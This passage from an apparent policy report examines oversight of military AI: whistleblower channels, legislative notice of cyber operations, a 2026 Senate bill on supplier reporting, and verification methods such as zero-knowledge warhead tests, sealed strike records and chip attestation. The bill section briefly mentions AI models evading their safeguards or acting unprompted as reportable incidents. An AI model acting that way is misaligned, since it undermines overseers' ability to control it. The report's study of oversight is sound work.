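The framework reverses this order. If an official objects to a summary, the member must keep reporting concerns to the company's leaders while lawyers examine the objection. The duty to report pauses only if an outside lawyer confirms a credible legal risk to the member. Under Turner's proposal, the company would pay for that lawyer and could not force the member to speak, but the member could still lose their clearance or face prosecution if a disclosure turned out to be illegal.

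Turner's claim is therefore too broad. It probably holds for opinions based on unclassified material, but a summary of secret files would need the government's agreement. A company could seek that agreement before signing the contract. Officials could approve three verdicts in advance: "complies", "does not comply" and "could not determine". They could also let the reviewer disclose how many files were examined and who chose them. Officials would find it harder to block only the unfavourable verdicts if they had approved the wording before anyone knew the result. If no verdict arrived, the rest of the body would have good reason to suspect a problem.

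### Employees who report breaches

An employee working on a deployment may know about files that reviewers have not been shown. Turner's framework would let any of the company's AI staff report a suspected breach, anonymously if they wished, to people with no responsibility for defence sales. Reports about secret programmes would go to cleared staff or cleared members of the body. Employees could also ask whether their own project complied. If they were told that executives had overridden a finding of non-compliance, the company could not require them to keep working on the project.

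American law already provides some channels for reporting. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, employees and contractors of intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees. Turner took the framework's short deadlines from this law. Another law protects defence contractors' employees from reprisals if they tell Congress, GAO or an inspector general about lawbreaking or gross mismanagement on a contract.

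These laws mainly cover illegality, waste and abuse. If the Pentagon uses a model lawfully but in a way the company promised to prevent, an engineer who learns of it may have nothing to report under them. In May 2025 senators from both parties introduced a bill that would bar AI companies from retaliating against employees who tell the federal government about AI security lapses, according to MeriTalk.

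Company contracts can discourage people from speaking even about matters that are not secret. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026, told the BBC that her contract forbade her from ever criticising Google. Google told the BBC that it has policies against retaliation and dedicated channels for raising concerns. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that by early November a Google executive had told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticise it. That helps former employees who want to discuss Google's published contracts and policies, but it does not release anyone from an agreement with the government.

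### What American and British committees can see

Legislators can learn about secret programmes without the supplier's cooperation. In the United States, the House and Senate intelligence committees normally receive notice of covert actions, which are operations in which the government intends to hide its role. In "extraordinary circumstances" the president can limit the notice to eight people: the two party leaders in each chamber, and the chair and senior opposition member of each intelligence committee. After 180 days, the president must open the notice to both full committees or give reasons for keeping it restricted.

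Military operations fall under other laws and are reported to other committees. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two of these laws. One requires the secretary of defence to give the defence committees written notice of certain sensitive operations, such as a raid to kill or capture a particular person, within 48 hours. The other requires the Pentagon to brief them quarterly on its offensive cyber operations, but the briefings need not show who authorised a particular operation.

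Malik and colleagues slightly overstate the contrast. They do not mention section 395 of the same part of the U.S. Code, which dates from 2017 and requires written notice within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation. Still, that notice comes after the operation, and a commander may have authorised the software weeks earlier.

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee can require information from the intelligence agencies and publishes reports after the prime minister has reviewed them for secrets. Its remit includes the National Cyber Force, which carries out the country's offensive cyber operations. But it can insist on examining a particular operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation has ended. This gives the prime minister a say in whether their own government is scrutinised.

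### Notice within 72 hours

Malik and colleagues propose that a government notify a legislative committee with access to secrets within 72 hours of authorising certain offensive cyber systems. The rule would cover systems that can start an operation without a person approving it at the time and that might damage civilian infrastructure. In the notice, the government would identify the intended targets and foreseeable side effects, and confirm that officials had recorded who was responsible and had weighed the likely civilian harm against the military gain. The committee would later publish a redacted finding.

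A notice like this could be a mere formality, so the committee could also question, in closed session, the technical staff who reviewed the system. Malik and colleagues argue that a false written statement is easy to write, but several people would find it hard to keep a false story consistent under repeated questioning. A member could ask an engineer which version of the software they tested, what they thought it might damage by accident, and who approved their review. The argument is plausible, but Malik and colleagues say they know of no direct test of it in the oversight of secret programmes.

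It also depends on legislators making the effort. Political scientists have long distinguished "police patrols", in which legislators go looking for problems, from "fire alarms", in which they wait for someone to complain. Patrols take more time and usually win fewer votes. With the 72-hour notice, members would know when and where to look, but they would still have to prepare the questions.

Malik and colleagues scored oversight bodies in six countries on their access to secrets, their power to compel evidence, whether they meet in closed session, whether they can publish findings, and whether they cover AI and cyber operations.

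| Body | Legal access to secrets | Main obstacle to a 72-hour notice |
|---|---|---|
| United States: intelligence committees | Yes | Military operations follow separate rules |
| Britain: Intelligence and Security Committee | Yes | It generally cannot examine operations still under way |
| Australia: joint intelligence committee | Yes | The law excludes particular operations, past, present or planned |
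| France: parliamentary intelligence delegation | Yes | The law excludes current operations and the instructions for them |
| Germany: parliamentary control panel | The government must inform it but can refuse | It does not oversee the military's cyber forces |
| India: defence committee | No | It has no right to secret briefings |

Five of the six have some legal access to secrets, but Malik and colleagues conclude that at most one, the American committees, could lawfully receive such a notice today, and only for covert action. The others are mostly barred from the operations the notice would describe. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a bargain in which governments accepted committees with access to secrets on condition that the committees did not second-guess operations under way.

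To check their scoring, they had three instances of a large language model score the same bodies separately. All three scored the American committees as able to receive the notice, Germany's as partly able, and the other four as unable. Copies of one model may misread a statute in the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three lawyers would be.

The finding also seems too strong for Britain. The 2013 law lets the committee consider an operation if the prime minister asks it to or if the agencies volunteer the information. A British government could therefore lawfully send such a notice, but the committee could not demand one. A safer conclusion is that at most one of the six has a right to such a notice.

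Malik and colleagues recommend something closer to the rule in Canada, which was not among the six. A Canadian minister can stop the country's review committee from examining an ongoing operation, but must give reasons, and the restriction lasts only until the operation ends. They would add a duty to notify the committee when an operation starts. Someone outside the executive would then have a dated record of the decision, even if ministers delayed the review.

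They also admit a serious weakness in the duty as they first describe it. It begins once the government has determined internally who commanded the deployment and is responsible for it, so a government could avoid the duty by never making that determination. They would fix this by tying the duty to the authorisation, since the system cannot lawfully run without one. Officials could still keep an offensive system outside the definition by calling it defensive or adding a nominal human approval. The committee would need occasional access to the list of excluded systems to detect this.

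### The October 2026 Senate bill

The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, a bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would have AI suppliers report regularly to the Pentagon. It would give the secretary of defence 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

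The companies would report their security practices, who has access to their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and any suspected sabotage. They would also report when a model had evaded its safeguards or acted without a prompt. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, and seven days to report a vulnerability or worrying behaviour once they knew it was serious. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that their information was still accurate and complete.

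The bill would give the Pentagon better evidence about its suppliers. A military that learns within a week that a model has been evading its safeguards can stop using it for targeting. But the reports would go only from the companies to the Pentagon, so the requirements that Vincent describes would not show a supplier, Congress or the public whether the Pentagon was keeping to its own limits. Depending on how the Pentagon defines an insider threat, the rules could also make employees more afraid to report misuse.

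The bill was a proposal in October. Its quickest route into law may be the annual defence bill, which was still before Congress in early December. Banks told Fox about bipartisan provisions in the defence bill that would require government AI contractors to report potential insider threats. In the House, Jackson (2026) proposed voluntary guidance on the same subject in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*.

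### Captured reviewers, empty summaries and silenced members

Critics of cleared review often worry about capture, meaning that reviewers come to share the interests of the people they check. In Turner's framework, the chief scientist appoints the board's members and can remove them with a written explanation, and most members would depend on the company for their salaries. Hassabis told a biographer that even a company with a governance board could not count on the board to act well in a crisis. Turner replies that an executive faces the same pressure with less transparency and worse incentives. This is a fair reply to anyone who proposes relying on executives instead, but it does not show that the board would resist that pressure.

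The government also has power over cleared reviewers because it grants their clearances. American courts rarely question a decision to revoke one. If a company had only two cleared reviewers, the Pentagon could stop their secret reviews by revoking both clearances or deciding that neither person had a need to know. Staff would see this in Turner's yearly count of restrictions on the body's access, though they might not learn the reason.

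A summary can also be true but tell readers little about how thorough the review was. A reviewer could write "I reviewed the deployment and it meets the standard" after a month of work or a single briefing. Turner proposes that the written findings list the materials reviewed and the criteria applied, which would make a superficial review easier to spot. The summary would be more informative if the reviewer also said whether they had chosen the files themselves, how many requests officials had refused, and what findings would have caused the deployment to fail. These details usually reveal less about operations than approval times or target lists do.

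Legislators can publish substantial findings from secret files when they have enough staff and time. In 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee released a summary of its study of CIA interrogations. The summary was hundreds of pages long and contradicted many of the agency's claims. Committee staff had spent years reading the CIA's records, and the committee had to negotiate with the executive branch over redactions.

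Members who receive only a briefing can do much less. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of the few legislators told about a secret NSA surveillance programme, wrote to the vice president that he could not evaluate it because he was not allowed to consult his staff or a lawyer. The programme continued, and the public learned of it from the *New York Times* more than two years later. Senator Wyden, whose question led to James Clapper's public denial in March 2013, knew from secret briefings that the denial was false but could not explain why without revealing the phone-records programme.

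The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in the chamber, but their colleagues can punish them for revealing secrets there. Committees can act without revealing anything by holding closed hearings or withholding money, as senators have tried to do over the Minab report. They need a majority to do this, and members outside the committee may have to vote on a funding cut without knowing what prompted it.

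## Technical proof that does not reveal secrets

A cleared reviewer can judge secret files, but everyone else has to trust the reviewer's conclusion. Arms control inspectors faced a harder version of this problem, because the United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other's claims about nuclear weapons and would not let each other study their designs. The two countries settled on measurements that let inspectors answer one agreed question and revealed little else. Researchers hope to do something similar for military AI, but much of the equipment they need does not exist yet.

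### Counting warheads through a sealed canister

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The ban covered the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, but not the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that carried one. The Soviet Union planned to keep SS-25s in sealed canisters on their launchers at some former SS-20 bases. American negotiators worried that a canister might hide an SS-20.

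Nuclear warheads give off neutrons that pass through the wall of a missile canister, and three warheads produce a different pattern from one. FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how inspectors used this difference. In the summer of 1989 an American team took benchmark readings at one SS-20 base and one SS-25 base, and Soviet escorts confirmed them. On later visits the inspectors took readings only from outside each canister, while the escorts watched and kept their own copy of the data. If a reading differed from the benchmark by more than 50%, the Soviets had to open the canister. Even if every reading passed, the inspectors could choose one canister at random and have it opened.

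A margin of 50% was enough to tell one warhead from three, and a rough measurement revealed less about the warhead's design. Opening a canister at random protected against a trick that fooled the detector. If one canister in nine held an SS-20 that passed the detector, the inspectors would still have had a one-in-nine chance of finding it on each visit.

This was the treaty's only check on the nuclear parts of the missiles, according to *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, the American weapons laboratory that designed the detectors. Inspectors later used the same equipment under two more treaties, START and New START, to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear really were, according to Sandia Lab News.

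### A test that shows only whether two objects match

A future treaty might limit individual warheads, including those in storage. Inspectors would then have to confirm that an object brought for dismantling was a real warhead and that nobody had removed its plutonium. A detailed radiograph would confirm both, but it would also show inspectors how to build the weapon. Engineers first tried an "information barrier", a computer that takes the secret measurement and shows only a green or red light. The host worries that the computer will leak the measurement, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged the light.

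*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, proposes a test in which nobody takes the secret measurement during the inspection. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their earlier paper, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, explains the idea with marbles. Alice wants to convince Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She secretly picks a random number and puts that many marbles into each of two buckets, then pours one bag into each bucket. Bob counts the marbles in each bucket. If the totals match, the bags held the same number, but Bob cannot tell how many marbles came from the bags. To show that the buckets started out equal, Alice prepares ten pairs and lets Bob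 check any nine before she uses the tenth.

For warheads, the detectors take the place of the buckets. They are tubes of gel in which neutrons leave bubbles that people can count.

1. The two sides agree on a total that every detector should show at the end, for example 1,200 bubbles.
2. The host works out in private how many bubbles a genuine warhead would produce in each detector, and preloads the detector with the difference. If the warhead would produce 700 bubbles in one tube and 300 in another, the host preloads them with 500 and 900.
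3. The host brings out two preloaded sets of detectors, the object under test, and a reference warhead that the inspector already accepts as genuine. The inspector decides at random which set to use with which object.
4. A machine fires neutrons through each object into its detectors.
5. Both sides count the bubbles. A genuine warhead gives about 1,200 in every tube, the same reading as if nothing had stood in the way.

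The small differences between tubes reveal nothing either. Random counts of this kind follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, and the sum of two Poisson counts is also Poisson. In the ideal case, each tube's count therefore has a mean and a variance of 1,200, whatever the shape of the warhead.

A host with a fake warhead could prepare a preload to fit the fake, but this works only if the inspector happens to pair the two, which has a 50% chance. Otherwise the readings are uneven and may expose part of the secret design, which gives the host another reason not to cheat. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. The exact figure after five is about 97%, since a cheating host would go undetected in all five rounds with probability (1/2)^5, or about 3%.

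Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the method in a laboratory at Princeton. Instead of warheads, they used two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under a hood, with a row of seven detectors. A matching set of cubes gave a flat reading. Of the four wrong arrangements they tried, swapping the pattern from left to right, adding a steel cube and removing one all produced unmistakable differences. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium was harder to detect. A genuine item would give a reading that uneven about 1.3% of the time, so the team suggested a stricter threshold or repeated tests for changes that small. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) reports a second experiment, with a method that can also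 distinguish isotopes. This matters because a fake could have the right shape but the wrong material.

A panel convened at Sandia noted that all the objects could match one another and still be empty containers (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015, *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*). The test proves only that objects match, so someone has to establish by other means that the reference warhead is real. Inspectors could pick one from a deployed missile and guard it from then on. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a "Warhead Passport", a cryptographic record for tracking each warhead.

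The panel also noted that a zero-knowledge proof convinces only the person who took part, because that person and the host could have faked the exchange together. Cryptographers usually want this property, but two governments would rather be able to convince third parties, and so would an inspector who reports to citizens on their own military. Citizens who did not make the random choices in the proof would still have to trust whoever did.

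### Sealing the record of each strike

Inspectors can examine digital records of how a military uses AI, and cryptography can show whether anyone has altered them. The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, no one can feasibly find two files with the same fingerprint or reconstruct a file from its fingerprint.

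A military could compute a fingerprint of each strike record when an officer approves the strike, then publish the fingerprint or give it to a court while keeping the record secret. Cryptographers call this a commitment. An investigator who later obtains the record can compute its fingerprint again. The two fingerprints will match only if nobody has changed the record since, for example by adding a missing approval. The public has still not seen the target file for the Minab school. A fingerprint of that file from 28 February would let an investigator confirm which version officers had used.

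Short records need an extra precaution. If a record contained only a date and the word "approved" or "refused", an enemy could compute both fingerprints and see which one the military had published. The military can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before computing the fingerprint and keeping the number with the record.

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed this kind of sealed record for a treaty against autonomous weapons. They are physicists in the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who favour such a treaty. They started from the problem that a remotely controlled drone might become autonomous at the flick of a software switch, and judged it "virtually impossible" to prove that no such switch exists. They therefore proposed checking afterwards that a person had ordered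 each attack:

1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands they gave, and a video of their hands on the controls. It also records codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A device on the console computes a fingerprint of the moments up to the order to attack and stores it with the time. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its hardware and software would be public.
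3. The console sends the fingerprint to a second glass box on the weapon, which has independently logged when the weapon fired. The order must have come first.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the fingerprints and check that the boxes work. The state keeps the records themselves.
5. If there is evidence that a weapon acted alone, the organisation asks for the record of that attack and compares it with the fingerprint.

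Gubrud and Altmann say that a thief who stole the fingerprints would get only "strings of gibberish". This slightly understates the risk, because the time stamps would show how many attacks there had been and when. A military could combine each day's fingerprints into one, publish that, and give the full list only to the inspectors.

The design was presented as a sketch for a treaty, but a government could use the same method at home. A legislature's audit office could hold the fingerprints, and its cleared staff could ask for particular records.

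### How many records to open

Sealed records make random checks more valuable, because the military must fix the contents of every record before it learns which ones a checker will open. Neither side should control the choice, so each could seal a secret number with a fingerprint and reveal it only after both numbers are sealed. The sum of the two numbers would then be used to start the random selection.

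Suppose a fraction f of the records breaks a rule. One random check misses a violation with probability 1 − f, so n independent checks find at least one violation with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. If 2% of records break the rule, 150 checks find at least one violation with probability 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95%.

| Share of records that break the rule | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
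|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed barely depends on how many records there are. A small audit office could therefore check a very large campaign for fairly common violations, but it would probably miss rare ones. A random check of 150 strikes out of 10,000 has only a 1.5% chance of including any particular strike, so it would almost certainly miss a single catastrophic mistake. To find it, the office would have to start from outside reports of civilian deaths and ask for the records of the strikes involved.

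If all 150 sampled records comply, the auditor can be fairly confident that the violation rate is below 2%, but a rate just under 2% would still mean nearly 200 violations in 10,000 strikes.

In principle, a checker might be able to verify the sampled records without reading them. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a sealed record contains an authorised officer's digital signature, dated before the weapon fired, without disclosing anything else. In 2015, the Sandia panel thought that even a simple proof about a fingerprinted message could take hours or days of computing. Newer proof systems are much faster, but they can only test conditions written as precise calculations.

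### What a sealed record cannot show

Sealing records does not ensure that they are complete, because a weapon fired outside the recording system leaves no record to seal. Numbering the records in order would reveal a deleted record, but not a firing that was never recorded. The second glass box helps because it logs the firing on the weapon itself. Auditors could also count missiles. If a depot issued 1,000 and got 40 back, there should be records for the other 960. Counting would not work for a search of intercepted messages or a cyber attack, because neither uses up anything an auditor can count.

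A fingerprint protects a false entry as well as a true one. An officer might write "checked recent imagery, no civilians present" without opening the image, and the record would still pass every test for tampering. More detailed recording makes such a lie riskier. If the console logged which images the officer opened and for how long, an auditor could see that the officer had approved the strike after four seconds without opening any. But Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult even to prove that a particular person gave the command.

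Some rules also require judgement. Under the law of war, an attack is disproportionate if its expected civilian harm is excessive compared with its expected military advantage. A sealed file might show that the commander expected eight civilian deaths and hoped to destroy a missile launcher. No calculation on the file can determine whether eight deaths was excessive, and two honest lawyers might disagree. The seal guarantees only that the estimate in the file is the one the commander had at the time.

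This also weakens the sampling arithmetic, which assumes that checkers recognise every violation they see. If they recognise only half, a 2% violation rate is as hard to detect as a 1% rate would otherwise be, and 150 checks have a 78% chance of finding a violation instead of 95%.

### Proving which software a chip is running

Another technique, hardware attestation, could show which AI model or rule a military computer is running. The chip's manufacturer builds in a secret key that nobody should be able to extract. When the computer starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software being loaded and signs that fingerprint with the key. An inspector checks the signature to confirm that the fingerprint came from a genuine chip, then compares it with the approved software's fingerprint. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) explains that the inspector can verify what is running, and on which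 device, without trusting the device's other software.

Attestation could help with weapons that change after their legal review. If officials approved one version of a target-recognition program, an attestation from a deployed weapon would show whether it still ran that version. If the program included a rule that an operator must confirm each target, removing the rule would change the program's fingerprint. But the attestation would not show whether the approved version worked well, what a user asked it, or whether anyone thought about the answer. *Who Governs the Machine?* similarly warns that running an AI agent on verified hardware is not enough to govern it.

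Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip already on sale, has a built-in key and can sign reports about its software (attestation). Nvidia developed these features for cloud customers who want to keep their data private. A military that owns the chip is a much more dangerous opponent, because it can take the chip apart in a laboratory. Researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, a similar but older Intel technology. Ansari also found that attestation did not yet cover work split across several AI chips, which large models need, and concludes that attestation strong enough for a treaty still needs research and development.

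*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stronger design. A second processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, monitor everything that passed between them, and sign statements about it. Both would be in a sealed case that erased the keys if anyone opened it. The paper also suggests a more speculative use, in which such devices in military drones could verify which limits on behaviour the software contains. It calls it a "very difficult problem" to stop a military from swapping the chip for an ordinary one when a war began.

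### Layers of verification for international agreements

No single device is likely to be secure enough to satisfy a rival state, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification. A state would have to show that its declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules and that it has no undeclared ones. Three layers are technical: security features inside AI chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure things like electricity use. The other three rely on people, through protected whistleblowing, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying.

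As with repeated audits, the layers' chances of detection compound only if the layers fail independently. If each had only a 40% chance of detecting a violation, all six would miss it about 5% of the time (0.6^6). These figures are invented, and the real layers would not be fully independent. For example, a government that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews. Baker and colleagues think that states could, with little preparation, start using the layers that rely on people, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress.

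*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would fingerprint all the data entering and leaving a data centre. The operator would keep the data, and the auditor would receive only the fingerprints. The auditor could then choose fingerprints at random and have a secure facility rerun the declared work to see whether it produced the same data. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of detecting it. The formula is the same as for strikes. Passive optical splitters would let both sides watch the same signal, so neither would have to trust a processor that the other had built.

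If a military used AI in such a data centre, the device could save every prompt and answer for an auditor, whereas a supplier's classifiers score them only for the supplier. The device would make it much harder to send the results of secret computing out of the building over the monitored cables, but it would not prevent the computing itself. Nobody has built it yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small engineering team.

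None of these devices help with a data centre that inspectors do not know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and concluded that, as dangerous AI needs fewer chips, finding hidden computers is the first task to become infeasible. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The paper cites a catalogue by the research group Epoch AI, which had located the buildings housing about 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch concentrated on very large sites, so a full search would find more. But hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner.

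| Method | What it can show | Stage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutron readings outside a canister | Whether a missile has one warhead or three | Used by treaty inspectors |
| Zero-knowledge warhead test | Whether two objects match | Laboratory experiments |
| Fingerprints of files | Whether a file has changed | In everyday use |
| Glass boxes on weapons | Whether an order came before an attack | Proposed |
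| Attestation by AI chips | Which software is running | On sale, but not secure enough for a treaty |
| Inspections of known data centres | What equipment is there | Possible now |
| Fingerprints of all data-centre traffic | Whether declared work matches the traffic | Designed but not built |
| Sealed second processor | What a chip has done | Proposed |

Ansari rated 20 such mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. For example, chips that reliably measure their own use might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

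### Can anyone verify limits on military AI?

Some experts doubt that the lessons of nuclear arms control apply to AI. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that INF inspectors relied on physical measurements that experts on both sides could check against an objective standard. Nobody can yet examine an AI model and convince other experts that it will not do something harmful. Fujimoto and Benz want more research on this problem, but they doubt that the time is right for formal limits, because private companies develop most AI, it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate, and important advances can come from small laboratories.

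Another difficulty is that the six layers cover projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, while Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small models may often be enough for narrow military purposes. A program that recognises tanks may run on one chip inside a drone. Unlike a Soviet SS-20 missile, it can be copied in minutes, and engineers may replace it the next week.

States have also not agreed on a rule to verify. SIPRI reports that after more than a decade of talks, they still disagree about how to define autonomous weapons. Its 2026 yearbook adds that they disagree about which ones to ban and which to restrict. In November 2026, a UN arms conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty because the United States and Russia opposed one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

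"Human control" is especially hard to measure. In 2013 Gubrud and Altmann asked what the Pentagon meant when it required an operator to "select" a target. It could mean moving a cursor over the target, or only saying "Go" when the machine offered a single option. Even with perfect records, an inspector could not tell whether a strike had followed the rule without knowing which of these counts as selecting.

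Gubrud and Altmann reply that a treaty could define the operator's role more precisely. It could require one unmistakable physical action to select a target whenever there was any ambiguity, and another to attack it. A glass box could record both actions, which would make part of human control measurable, but an officer can press two buttons without thinking. Gubrud and Altmann also want commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on a machine's assessment. This requirement would address the real concern, but it is much harder to verify, and many current targeting systems would probably not meet it.

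*Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* argues that verification does not have to be perfect, because record checks, inspections and intelligence would together make cheating too risky to be worth its uncertain benefits. The paper predicts that an autonomous force strong enough to threaten a major power would need tests too large to hide. This is plausible for a swarm designed to destroy warships, but less so for a software update to drones that a military already owns. Ansari similarly thinks that treaty hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' safeguards do, because no device can withstand every attack by a state.

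AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, suggests that states that want limits could get around the diplomatic deadlock by writing a treaty among themselves, with a deadline and majority votes, as others did for cluster munitions in the Oslo process. The treaty would not immediately bind the largest military powers, but it could create a standard that later puts pressure on them. The publication also finds that the most durable verification systems emerged when rivals had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it. Governments may not yet see military AI this way.

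The sceptics have the better case about a ban on possessing autonomous weapons, because inspectors would have to prove that a piece of software does not exist. Their objections are weaker against checks on how a military uses weapons it admits to having. A country could define human approval for its own forces, seal the record of every strike, and let its own auditors open a random sample, without waiting for Russia or any other country to agree on the definition. The definition might be too lenient, but auditors could still check whether officers had followed it, and critics could challenge it if it were public.
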